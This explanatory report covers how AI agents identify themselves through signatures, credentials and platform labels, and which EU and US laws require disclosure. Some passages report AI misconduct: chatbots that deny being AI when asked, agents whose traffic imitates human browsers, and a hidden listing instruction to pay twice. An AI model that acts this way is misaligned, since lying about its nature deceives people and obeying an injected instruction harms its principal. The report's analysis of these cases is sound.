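# Identity and verification signals for AI agents among human and automated accounts

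## What an identity signal can tell people and services about an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or paying for goods, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents now work in online marketplaces, inboxes and social platforms, which people built for dealing with one another. An identity signal is anything attached to an agent's account, message or web request that helps others work out what they are dealing with. It can be the word "automated" on a profile, a sentence at the top of an email, or a string of characters that only a computer can check.

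Websites have tried to keep software out for decades, mostly with CAPTCHAs, small puzzles that were easy for humans and hard for programs. But many AI agents act for customers the website wants, so detecting software is only a first step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers and credentials that establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". These are separate claims, and establishing one doesn't establish the others, even when an agent is doing an ordinary task.

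### Six claims about a bicycle buyer

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a used bicycle for no more than €250. The agent finds one listed at €240, messages the seller about the state of the frame, pays through the marketplace and emails a courier to arrange collection. The woman is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The company that runs the agent is its operator. The seller, the marketplace and the courier are relying parties, meaning that each has to decide whether to trust the agent. If that trust is misplaced, the seller may hand over the bicycle for a payment that later bounces, the marketplace may have to refund money the woman never agreed to spend, and the courier may drive across town for nothing.

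A signal could carry any of six claims to them:

- automation: software is doing the writing or the paying;
- operator: this particular company runs the software;
- principal: the agent acts for this particular person or organisation;
- authority: the agent may do this particular thing;
- personhood: a human being stands behind the account, whoever that is;
- reliability: the agent generally carries out its instructions correctly.

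A signal that supports one claim about an account can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. An account accurately labelled "automated" may belong to a twenty-line script that sends the same offer to every bicycle seller in the city, with no buyer or money behind it. Even a verified agent identity doesn't establish what kind of software is using it, because a plain script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They propose using reading-comprehension questions to test for a language model, the kind of AI that drives most agents. Eight models answered with 96.5% accuracy overall, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A pass is evidence that a model took part in that exchange, but it doesn't show whose model it was or whom it was working for. The claim that an account is automated can also become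 false while the other claims remain true. If a buyer takes over the chat window from her agent to haggle in person, a human is writing the messages, but the operator, the principal and the spending limit don't change.

Correctly identifying an agent's operator doesn't show whether the account holder authorized the agent. A thief with a customer's marketplace password could use a well-known company's agent through her account, and the operator's name would still be accurate. Conversely, the customer could run a home-made agent under a famous name to get past the marketplace's filters. She would have consented to its actions and be spending her own money, but the operator's name would be false. Copying a name takes one line of code. According to DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, the security company sent requests under a copied ChatGPT name to 698,214 websites, and 79.7% let them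 through. DataDome sells protection against this kind of impersonation, and a site that lets anyone read its pages has little reason to check names, so the figure shows how rarely sites check but not how often they are harmed.

Principal and authority are the two things people most often confuse. If the woman asked only whether the frame was cracked and the agent bought the bicycle, it was acting for her but had no permission to pay. An agent can also have permission while its principal is undisclosed or misstated. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extra lines in a web request, one naming the agent system, one for the user it represents and one with a token for delegation, meaning a principal's grant of limited authority. In the paper's worked example, the user is "anonymous" but the token still links to a real customer's access rights. A marketplace could learn that the purchase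 is permitted without learning who permitted it. If the agent then gives the courier the name of the woman's flatmate, taken from an old order, the permission is still valid but the stated principal is wrong.

Confirming that a person is behind an account doesn't show whether the account can be trusted. A swindler would pass any accurate test of being human, and a bicycle shop's restocking agent may be properly authorised and good at its job even though its principal is a company and no individual is behind the account.

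The sixth thing a signal can convey is reliability, which none of the other five implies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses an identity credential to record who is acting and with what authority, and a separate profile to record how far anyone can rely on the agent and within what bounds. *AgentDID* (2026) gives an example of what a machine-readable reliability claim might look like, with a score of 0.785 out of 1 on a general test of agents and 0.75 on web shopping. Such scores describe the agent in general, and the thief's agent may have excellent ones too. They do not cover this evening's session, in which the bicycle listing may contain a hidden instruction to pay the seller twice.

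### Marks for people and marks for machines

The seller reads her messages on a phone. An identity signal reaches her as a label (a visible mark that an account or message is automated or AI-generated), a disclosure (any way of telling a person that they are dealing with an AI), or a verification badge (a sign that a platform or some other body has checked something about the account). She cannot test any of these herself, and anyone can type "I am an AI assistant" or leave it out.

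Machines can do better by using pairs of keys. The operator's software generates two long, related numbers, keeps one as the secret key and publishes the other as the public key. The software combines a message with the secret key to produce a signature, a short piece of data that anyone can check against the message using the public key. If someone changes €240 to €420 in the message, the check fails. The scheme works only if nobody can, in practice, work out the secret key from the public key.

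An identifier alone does not prove who is presenting it, just as knowing a passport number does not prove that you hold the passport. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which a marketplace chooses a message *c* and sends it to the agent as a challenge. The agent returns a signature, σ = Sign(secret key, *c*), and the marketplace accepts it only if σ is valid under the public key on record for that identifier. If *c* is new each time, a recorded signature cannot be reused.

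The marketplace has then established only control of a key, and a swindler can make a key pair in a second. *WebAgents* (2026), which describes a way of distributing signed agent programs, notes that a valid signature ties content to a key but does not show that the signer deserves trust or that the program is safe.

A credential links a key to a claim about the agent that holds it, such as that it is a particular company's agent. The credential is a machine-readable statement signed by an issuer, the body that checks the claim and vouches for it. The marketplace needs the issuer's public key and some reason to believe the issuer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that web browsers already do this every time they open a secure page, by following a chain of signatures from the site's certificate back to an authority they trust. An issuer can also set an expiry date or revoke the credential early.

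Some machine-readable statements about agents have no independent issuer. One example is the "agent card", a file in which an operator lists what its agent can do and who runs it. A computer can read the card but can't check whether it is true. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, observes that operators write these cards themselves and no third party attests to the contents, so a dishonest operator can publish whatever it likes.

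Services often combine the two kinds of mark. For example, a marketplace might check an agent's signature and then show the seller a label or badge. The seller then relies on the marketplace and on her own guess about what it checked.

### An ID for one running agent

Much of the current thinking goes back to *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from a gap in the law, where a rule may require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI but not which one. It models an agent's ID on an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft with its own maintenance history rather than a type such as the Boeing 747. For agents, the equivalent of a single aircraft is an instance, roughly one chat session with one user and one history. Two people could send the same company's agent to buy the same bicycle, and an attacker could have hijacked only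 one of the two instances.

Chan and colleagues argue that existing identifiers are too coarse to identify individual agents. A user account groups together everything that one person's agents do, and an access token for one service is meaningless to other services. Their ID combines an identifier for the instance with a set of attributes, and most of the paper discusses the choices that follow from this design.

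One proposed identifier combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. Each new chat gets a new instance code, but a saved chat keeps its code when the user reopens it, because its history still affects how it will behave. If the operator changes the underlying model, the system code changes.

Attributes can be almost anything, including past incidents, test results, the instructions the instance is working under, and its links to other instances. If the bicycle agent starts a helper to deal with the courier, the helper's ID could name the bicycle agent as its parent. For a first version, the paper suggests only a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of the system's incidents, and these links between parent and helper.

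The seller and the marketplace would receive the ID during the deal, and an auditor or a regulator might get it afterwards, but not everyone should see all of it. For example, the agent's instructions might reveal a hijacking, which the marketplace would want to know about, but they also contain the woman's €250 limit, which the seller could exploit.

How well anyone can verify an agent's ID depends on preventing three attacks: someone may alter the ID in transit, forge one in the name of a reputable author, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, the author's signature against forgery, and techniques for binding an ID to a particular output against misattachment. The relying party must also trust the author, and the attributes must be accurate, but Chan and colleagues leave both of these important conditions outside their analysis. An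 ID could therefore pass every check and still link to an outdated description. In their own example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 as of April 2024 without updating the system card.

The strongest argument for the scheme is that it would help when an agent malfunctions. Suppose the bicycle agent starts flooding sellers on five marketplaces with messages. Each marketplace can block it but has no reliable way to identify it to the others. With a shared ID, all five can report the same instance to the operator, who can shut it down. According to the paper, however, the operator may not respond, people who run agents on their own computers may have no ID to show, and users may lend IDs to one another. A shared ID could also let services track the woman from one to the next, much as cookies do. The recommendation is therefore to run limited trials, mainly where agents move money or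 contact people (the bicycle agent does both), and to keep admitting agents without IDs.

### What operators had documented by the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of deployed agents. It covers 30 prominent products as they stood on 31 December 2025, with separate entries for how each agent identifies itself to humans and how it does so technically. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to the business.

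Seven of the 30 agents published both a stable name for their web requests and the ranges of network addresses the requests come from. Six used home or local addresses and names resembling the Chrome browser's, so that their traffic looks like a person's. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

These counts are based on documents. Staufer and colleagues read public material, looked at some interfaces and wrote to the developers, few of whom replied in substance, but they did not test how any agent introduces itself. Some of the 21 may well identify themselves as AI in practice, so the paper's heading, that most agents "do not disclose their AI nature", goes further than its evidence. The entry for Anthropic's Claude Code shows how much judgement is involved. Anthropic publishes names for its web traffic but no fixed addresses, and its usage policy forbids customers to pass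 Claude off as a human. The researchers infer from this policy that deployments must not hide what they are, but a deployment could follow the rule without volunteering that it is an AI. The Index also leaves out single-purpose agents, such as one built only to buy bicycles.

In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still carried the 2025 edition. The closest thing to another count is DataDome's undated statement that 80% of agents do not identify themselves in a way others can verify, but the company gives neither its method nor the number of agents it examined. One of the Index's findings is now out of date, because Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, guidance added to its documentation in May 2026, states that Google now signs some of the requests its own agent makes.

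Fewer studies test agents' behaviour than examine their documentation. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents through flight booking, shopping and forum tasks on their own website. The detection service of Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, detected one of the seven. The test did not measure disclosure, but it suggests that a website learns little about an agent whose operator has not chosen to mark it.

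### Which signals can carry which claim

Some signals in the table are only as good as the honesty of whoever wrote them, and the entries note where that is so.

| Claim | Marks people see | Marks machines check |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Label on the account or message; disclosure in the conversation | Program name in the web request (easy to copy); challenge that tests for a language model |
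| Operator | Company name in the profile or disclosure (self-declared); verification badge, if the platform checked the company | Signature under the operator's published key; credential from an issuer; published network addresses |
| Principal | "Writing on behalf of…" in a message (self-declared) | Credential that links the agent to the person or organisation |
| Authority | Stated limits on what the agent may agree to (self-declared) | Signed delegation covering the specific action, with limits and an expiry date |
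| Personhood | Badge, if the platform checked for a human | Proof of personhood |
| Reliability | Certification mark; ratings from earlier dealings | Test results signed by an issuer; ID linked to incident records |

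## What the law requires agents to disclose

Until recently, a company that ran an agent could mostly decide whether the agent would identify itself as software, and most of the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed had no documented practice of doing so. In the European Union, companies largely lost that choice on 2 August 2026, when Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply. In the United States, whether an agent must identify itself depends on the state, on whether the conversation concerns a sale and, in California, on what the person using the software intended. Almost all of these rules cover only automation, the first of the six claims that a signal can carry.

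### The EU's duty on whoever supplies the agent

The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The bicycle buyer's agent comes from the company that runs it, so its operator is also its provider. A shop that buys a support agent from a software company is a deployer under the Act. Article 50(1) does not apply to deployers, so the software company has to build the disclosure in.

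The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads the article. A provider outside the EU has the same duty if people in the EU use its agent's output. The duty applies even if the provider gives the agent away or publishes its code. A shop that retrains an agent it bought and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

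The duty applies when an AI system is meant to interact directly with people ("natural persons" in the law). An out-of-office reply doesn't count because the software behind it isn't AI. A single exchange is enough, even if the agent starts it, such as by messaging a bicycle seller. The article doesn't cover traffic between two programs if none of it is meant to reach a person.

Under the Guidelines' paragraph on agents, the article covers an agent that makes bookings, manages correspondence, negotiates or buys things if it can interact with the person instructing it or with anyone else during the task. The provider often can't know in advance whom the agent will meet. An email to a courier, for example, might reach a dispatcher or a booking program. The Commission therefore expects the provider to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a human is reasonably likely,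 including a human acting for a company. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

The same paragraph also says agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", known as the principal. The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who answers for the consequences. The duty to disclose the principal has a weaker legal basis than the rest, because Article 50(1) itself, as the European Commission summarises it, requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If an agent discloses that it is an AI but not whom it acts for, its provider is therefore ignoring the Commission's advice, but it is unclear whether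 the provider is also breaking the law. The Commission also does not explain how precisely the agent must identify the principal. "I am an AI agent acting for a private buyer", which leaves out the woman's name, may or may not be enough.

The disclosure must reach each person no later than their first interaction with the agent, and it must be easy to notice, understand and distinguish from the surrounding content. One prominent notice is usually enough. The European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with children, and where people need to keep control over what an agent is doing. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about this.

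For email, the Commission gives the example of a label at the top of the message. It also lists methods that aren't enough on their own: a notice in the terms and conditions, invisible metadata, the bare word "assistant", and a general statement that a website's services use AI. So the signatures and credentials described earlier can't satisfy Article 50(1) by themselves, because the bicycle seller never sees them. The Commission does want agents to disclose their identity verifiably where feasible. It suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, which store officially recognised electronic documents, could hold proof of an agent's identity and authorisations.

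There are two exceptions. The first is that a provider need not disclose what is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard borrowed from EU consumer law. The European Commission reads this narrowly and wants almost no doubt to remain. People's general awareness that chatbots exist doesn't make any particular chatbot obvious, and the exception doesn't apply if the audience could include children, elderly people or others who may find it harder to tell. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot doesn't if users may take its replies for a human's. An agent that sends a polite question about a bicycle frame through a public marketplace wouldn't qualify either. The second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent,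 but not services through which the public reports crimes.

A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the EU's AI Office takes over when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. Anyone affected, including the bicycle seller, can complain.

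The EU amended the AI Act only days before the deadline, through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and were due to take effect three days later. The law firm COBALT notes that they postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but not the start of Article 50. Within that article, they gave extra time only for Article 50(2), which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks. Providers of agents already on the market got no extra time to make those agents disclose that they were AI.

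### California's BOT Act and the bill to widen it

California's legislature passed SB 1001, the BOT Act, in 2018 to regulate automated accounts. The Act defines a "bot" as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (2019) forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity, to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and to bring about a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

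Most undisclosed agents would easily pass this test. If the buyer's agent signs its message "Anna" and asks whether the frame is cracked, the seller may well assume Anna is human, but the question is genuine and deceives her about nothing else. Even when someone has the forbidden purpose, the facts "may often be hard to prove", as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026).

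The Act's prohibition uses the word "online", which the Act defines as appearing on any public-facing website or app. On that wording, the prohibition covers a bot on a small local marketplace. Private email fits the definition poorly, since a message to a courier doesn't appear on anything public-facing. The Act separately defines an "online platform" as a public website or app with at least 10 million US visitors a month for most of the past year. That size threshold matters for a different provision, not the prohibition. Under that provision, the Act imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms.

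In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410 to replace this narrow approach with a general duty. The first version required disclosure before any interaction. The later text, which AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) reproduces, would require it when the bot first communicates with a person. The bot would also have to answer truthfully if asked whether it was human, and never try to mislead people about it. These duties would apply regardless of intent or the subject of the conversation.

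The bill would also have made smaller changes to the law's scope. It would have covered an automated "account or application" if a reasonable person could take it for a human and substantially all of its output came from generative AI. The duties would have fallen on any person who used a bot "to autonomously communicate" with someone else. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the bill's author agreed to that limit to exclude bots with some human oversight. The bill would also have repealed the exemption for platforms' service providers and let the Attorney General and local prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation, whereas the BOT Act has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

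AB 410 did not become law. According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly passed it 77 to 2 in June 2025 and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in July, but it stopped in another committee on 29 August, "held under submission". That was the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, which reviews bills for their cost. Its analysis, *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), warned of unknown but possibly significant costs to the courts from new lawsuits, though the record doesn't establish that this is why the bill stalled. GovBuddy's bill tracker, *AB 410* (2025), still listed it there in summer 2026, and the two-year legislative session has since ended.

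### Maine, New Jersey and Utah

Three other states have laws that cover ordinary commercial chatbots, each with a different trigger. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires anyone who uses a chatbot, or any other computer technology, in trade and commerce with a consumer to give clear and conspicuous notice if the use could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human. The trader's intent is irrelevant, and DLA Piper points out that a plaintiff need not prove that anybody was misled. The statute doesn't specify when to give the notice. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice under Maine's general consumer law.

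New Jersey's law is older and in some ways stricter. Anyone who uses an online bot to contact people in New Jersey about the sale or advertising of goods or real estate, or to seek their support in an election, must clearly disclose the bot at the outset (New Jersey Legislature, 2019). The law applies regardless of the user's intent or whether anyone is confused. *Legislation Aims to Protect New Jersey Residents*, from the New Jersey Assembly Democrats, lists penalties of $2,500 for a first offence, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each one after that.

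Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the individual clearly and unambiguously asks. Members of regulated occupations must disclose it prominently, without being asked, in higher-risk dealings such as those involving health, financial or legal services. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a supplier can avoid penalties if its AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the interaction.

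The Federal Trade Commission Act also applies, and it forbids deceptive commercial practices nationwide. DLA Piper interprets it as often requiring a company to disclose a chatbot, but only where the chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what the consumer does. State legislatures have recently focused more on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. About a dozen states had passed laws on these by the middle of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Some of these laws require a reminder every few hours that the companion is not human. Many exempt chatbots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, so they have little bearing on agents that buy and sell.

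### Three conversations under six rules

The table shows how the wording of each rule applies to three conversations. In the first, a shop's support agent answers a customer. In the second, the bicycle buyer's agent messages a private seller. In the third, an agent drafts an email to the courier, and the woman reads it and presses "send". Several entries are judgements, and a court might disagree with them.

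| Rule | Shop's support agent | Buyer's own agent | Draft that a person sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Applies; the provider must build in disclosure | Applies to the provider, not the buyer; the Commission also expects disclosure of the principal | Does not apply if the person properly reviews the text |
| California, BOT Act | Only if the shop means to deceive the customer to make a sale | Only if the buyer means to deceive the seller to get the deal | Does not apply; a person is acting |
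| Maine | Applies if a reasonable consumer could take it for a human | Doubtful; the seller is not dealing with a business | Unlikely to apply; the recipient is dealing with a human |
| New Jersey | Applies if the chat concerns the sale or advertising of goods | Appears to apply if software runs substantially the whole account | Unlikely to apply; the account is not automated |
| Utah | Applies if the customer clearly asks | Does not apply; the buyer is not a supplier | Does not apply; the buyer is not a supplier |
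| California, AB 410 (not law) | Would apply from the first message | Would apply, and the duty would fall on the buyer | Would not apply; the agent does not communicate autonomously |

Every rule can apply to the shop's agent. Almost none apply to the drafted email, reasonably, because a person has read the words and adopted them as her own. It is less clear how much reading that requires. The European Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty, and it exempts AI text only where humans have "properly reviewed" it and sent it as the main parties to the conversation. A woman who approves forty drafts in a minute without opening them has arguably reviewed none of them. The drafting tool may also have to put a machine-readable mark on its text under Article 50(2), unless it only helps with standard editing, but the courier would not see that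 mark.

The rules fit a buyer's own agent worst. Maine and Utah wrote their laws to protect consumers from businesses, but here the consumer is using the software. New Jersey's law has no such limit, but it depends on the kind of account the agent uses. The New Jersey Legislature's *Definitions relative to use of bots* (2023) define a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are all or substantially all "not directly generated by a live natural person". If the buyer has used her marketplace account by hand for years and lends it to an agent for one evening, the account probably isn't a bot, even though software wrote every message the seller received. California's definition has the same weakness, which AB 410 would have avoided by covering applications as well as accounts.

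The EU's approach suits personal agents better, because the provider can build disclosure into every copy of the agent, whereas few private buyers will read a disclosure statute. But Article 50(1) imposes no duty on the user, and the Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If a user tells the agent to sign with the user's name and not mention AI, only the provider's design can stop it from complying. The European Commission holds providers responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, which suggests that the agent should refuse. It is less clear whether someone who writes their own agent counts as a provider. The definition includes individuals, but the Commission's examples of providers that build a system for their own use are companies and other organisations such as public authorities.

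The marketplace between buyer and seller has few disclosure duties of its own. A platform that only passes on what other people's AI systems have produced is not a deployer under the AI Act. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve labels but can't use Article 50 to require this. California similarly exempts platforms' service providers. An agent could therefore disclose itself as the law requires, and its message could still reach the seller unlabelled if the marketplace's app cut off the first line.

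Even if agents fully complied with these rules, the seller would learn little. An agent can satisfy all four state laws by saying "You are dealing with an AI", without naming its operator or principal. Only the Commission's non-binding paragraph on agents calls for disclosing the principal, and none of the rules requires the agent to tell the seller what it has authority to agree to. California has long required more disclosure for automated phone calls, but no equivalent rule exists for agents that write. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, when a business uses an automatic dialling machine to play a recorded message, a live person must first announce the name, address and telephone number of the organisation behind the call.

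### The dispute over broader duties

Supporters of AB 410 argued that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a human, whatever the subject. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) quotes tests by the magazine WIRED of Meta's celebrity-style chatbots, which carried a notice that AI generated their messages. Despite the notice, a chatbot modelled on a chef replied "I'm the real deal, baby!" when asked whether it was an AI, and kept denying it. The BOT Act does not cover this case, because nobody was selling anything or seeking a vote, and Meta had made a disclosure. A duty to answer truthfully would cover it. Microsoft supported the bill, and the committee had received no timely opposition by its hearing in July 2025.

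The argument from fraud is weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed to the $3.4 billion that Americans over 60 lost to fraud of all kinds in 2023, but it conceded that criminals probably wouldn't disclose their bots. It hoped that labels on legitimate bots would teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. But people who get used to seeing labels may mistake a scammer's unlabelled agent for a human.

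The main objection in California concerned free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a disclosure rule for all chatbots, not just deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. It argued that humans write the code and that some chatbots deliver their authors' words. The committee accepted this argument for scripted programs but not for language models, whose makers don't choose the output. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case, which suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as technology loosens the connection between a human's choices and a machine's output. The committee also said that courts usually judge disclosure rules more leniently than restrictions on speech, and that the bill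 didn't restrict what bots could discuss.

The committee acknowledged that some bots follow a person's message so closely that the person's own speech rights are at stake. A personal agent comes closer to this than a shop's chatbot does. When an agent passes on a user's dictated question word for word, a compulsory "I am an AI" is attached to the user's own speech. The free speech objection is much weaker when the agent haggles for an hour in sentences the user has never seen. AB 410 reflected this difference fairly well by covering only autonomous communication.

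The objection about anonymity depends on what the agent has to disclose. Saying that it is an AI doesn't reveal who the woman is, but under a strict reading of the Commission's paragraph on agents, it would also have to give her name to every seller it contacted, including those she never bought from. A business that answers customers has little claim to that kind of privacy, but a private person asking about a second-hand bicycle has a good one. Even a rule that requires disclosing only automation can threaten anonymity when someone enforces it, because a person who writes under a pseudonym and is suspected of being a bot may have to reveal her identity to prove she isn't one.

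The duties also differ in cost. An opening notice is cheap, since the developer can fix it as the first message or put a banner above the chat window. Making sure that an agent never claims to be human is harder, because a language model can produce answers that nobody planned. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that companies have had to pay many testers to try to provoke such answers and still miss some, but it expected automated testing to reduce the expense. That reasoning works for a developer, but AB 410 put the duty on whoever used the bot, and a private buyer can't run such tests. If her agent, trying to buy a €240 bicycle, messaged forty sellers without disclosing that it was a bot, and a court counted each seller as a separate violation, she would owe $40,000.

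## Labelling automated accounts on messaging and social platforms

Platforms have few legal duties to mark agents, but they control what users see on screen, so in practice they decide whether a label appears. An account can get a label in three ways. The platform can apply one automatically when a developer creates the account through its API, the official channel for connecting outside software. The owner can declare that the account is automated. Or the platform can infer from the account's behaviour that software is running it.

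### Automatic, declared and inferred labels

The messaging app Telegram labels bot accounts automatically. A developer registers a bot and receives a special account that needs no phone number. According to Telegram's *Bots*, these accounts show a "bot" label in the chat where a person's account would show an online status. Telegram hosts more than 10 million bots, and their owners don't have to remember to add the label. The chat services Discord and Slack have long put a similar "APP" tag beside the names of software accounts.

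An automatic label depends on how the software connects, so an agent that opens the ordinary website in a browser, logs in with a person's password and types into the message box doesn't get one. Discord forbids people to automate ordinary user accounts ("self-bots"), but it doesn't tag accounts just because they break this rule. Conversely, if a shop's staff answer customers by hand through a bot account, the customers still see the "bot" label.

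Declared labels depend on the owner to set them and keep them accurate. On the social network Mastodon, the owner ticks a box marked "This is an automated account". Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes ticking it as polite if no human monitors the account. The label is wrong when an honest owner forgets to untick the box after taking over from the software, or when a dishonest owner never ticks it. Martin Cid Magazine objected to a voluntary label that Instagram introduced in May 2026 on the grounds that the accounts most likely to mislead viewers are the least likely to use it.

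A platform can infer that an account is automated without the owner's cooperation, but it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 2% of a million accounts are secretly automated, and that a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the humans. It would flag 18,000 automated accounts and 9,800 people, so about a third of the "automated" labels would be false. These rates are invented, but humans greatly outnumber hidden bots on most services, so even a small error rate among humans produces many false labels. People who schedule their posts are obvious candidates for a false label, and *Reddit Is Cracking Down on Automated Accounts* (2026), by the scheduling-software company Postpone, warned its customers to pay attention for this reason. Detectors also miss agents. Cloudflare's service caught one of the seven that Wang and colleagues tested.

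### Reddit's [App] label

Reddit uses all three methods. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts using automation in permitted ways would carry an [App] label. The label has two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Apps built on Reddit's Developer Platform get "Developer Platform App", and other automated accounts get "App", whether the developer registered them or Reddit identified them. Reddit notified the accounts it had already identified and asked developers to register the rest. Developers who registered before the end of June could qualify for a bounty if they moved their software to the Developer Platform.

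Reports differ on where the label appears. Help Net Security says it moves from the app's content to its profile starting 31 March, Social Media Today places it in the username, and the marketing company Foundation places it on both the profile and posts. People on Reddit mostly read comments in a thread, where they can see usernames but have to click to see profiles. A label that appears only on the profile would therefore miss readers who weren't already suspicious enough to check.

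Reddit's label describes who operates an account, not who wrote its posts. A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer therefore gets no label, while a script that reposts a human editor's weather warnings does. Reddit plans no sitewide action against people who write their posts with AI, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. An unregistered account that shows signs of automation, such as posting very fast, may have to confirm that a human runs it.

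Reddit at first mainly requested registration, but it now plans to cut off apps that refuse. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 14,000 apps had registered by the autumn. Reddit stopped accepting new requests for public access to its API on 31 October. On 12 January 2027 it will start cutting off apps that have neither registered nor answered its messages, and in March it will end public access. Bots will then have to run on the Developer Platform or under a commercial agreement with Reddit.

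This should make the plain "App" label rarer and the automatic one more common. But an agent that works through a browser doesn't need the API, and closing the API gives developers who don't want to register a reason to switch to browsers. Huffman seems aware of this, since Social Media Today quotes him including "web agents" in a list of things that might prompt Reddit to check for a human.

### What other platforms require

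X (formerly Twitter) requires automated accounts to display a label and stay connected to a human-run account, according to its help page *About automated account labels*. The owner turns the label on in the account's settings, and it then appears under the name and handle and sometimes on posts. The label also shows which human-run account manages the bot. This gives readers someone to complain to, which the other labels here don't, although the manager may use a pseudonym. The help page still refers to a "test group", so it may not describe exactly what users see today.

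Bluesky separates making labels from displaying them. It runs on the AT Protocol, whose *Labels* explains that each label has a source, a subject and a short value, so software can tell who applied it. Owners can label their own accounts, or an independent labelling service can do it. Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* describes how readers can then hide anything with a given label, see a warning or ignore the label. This design avoids letting one company make the final decision about which accounts are bots. However, the same account can appear differently to two people, and a casual user, such as someone selling a bicycle, is unlikely to have chosen a labelling service beforehand.

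WhatsApp has long forbidden unauthorised automation of ordinary accounts. It allows businesses to automate replies through its business tools if customers have a clear way to reach a human. Its business profile identifies an account's principal as a business but does not show whether staff or software is writing the messages.

The last column of the table is a judgement about where each arrangement is weakest.

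| Platform | How an account gets a label | What the reader sees | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Developer registers, or Reddit identifies the account | "Developer Platform App" or "App" | Browser agents on ordinary accounts |
| Telegram, bot account | Automatic | "bot" in the chat | Humans who answer through the bot account |
| Telegram, personal account with a connected bot | No label for the recipient | The person's name and picture | The recipient can't tell who is writing |
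| Discord | Automatic | "APP" beside the name | Software on ordinary accounts, which Discord forbids |
| Slack | Automatic | "APP" beside the name | Apps that a person authorises to post in their name |
| WhatsApp | No general automation label | Business profile | Staff and software share one profile |
| X | Owner switches it on, as the rules require | "Automated" under the name and handle | Owners who ignore the rule |
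| Bluesky | Owner or a labelling service | Depends on the reader's settings | Readers who use no labelling service |
| Mastodon | Owner ticks a box | "Automated" on the account | Owners who don't tick it |

### Instagram and the difference between accounts and content

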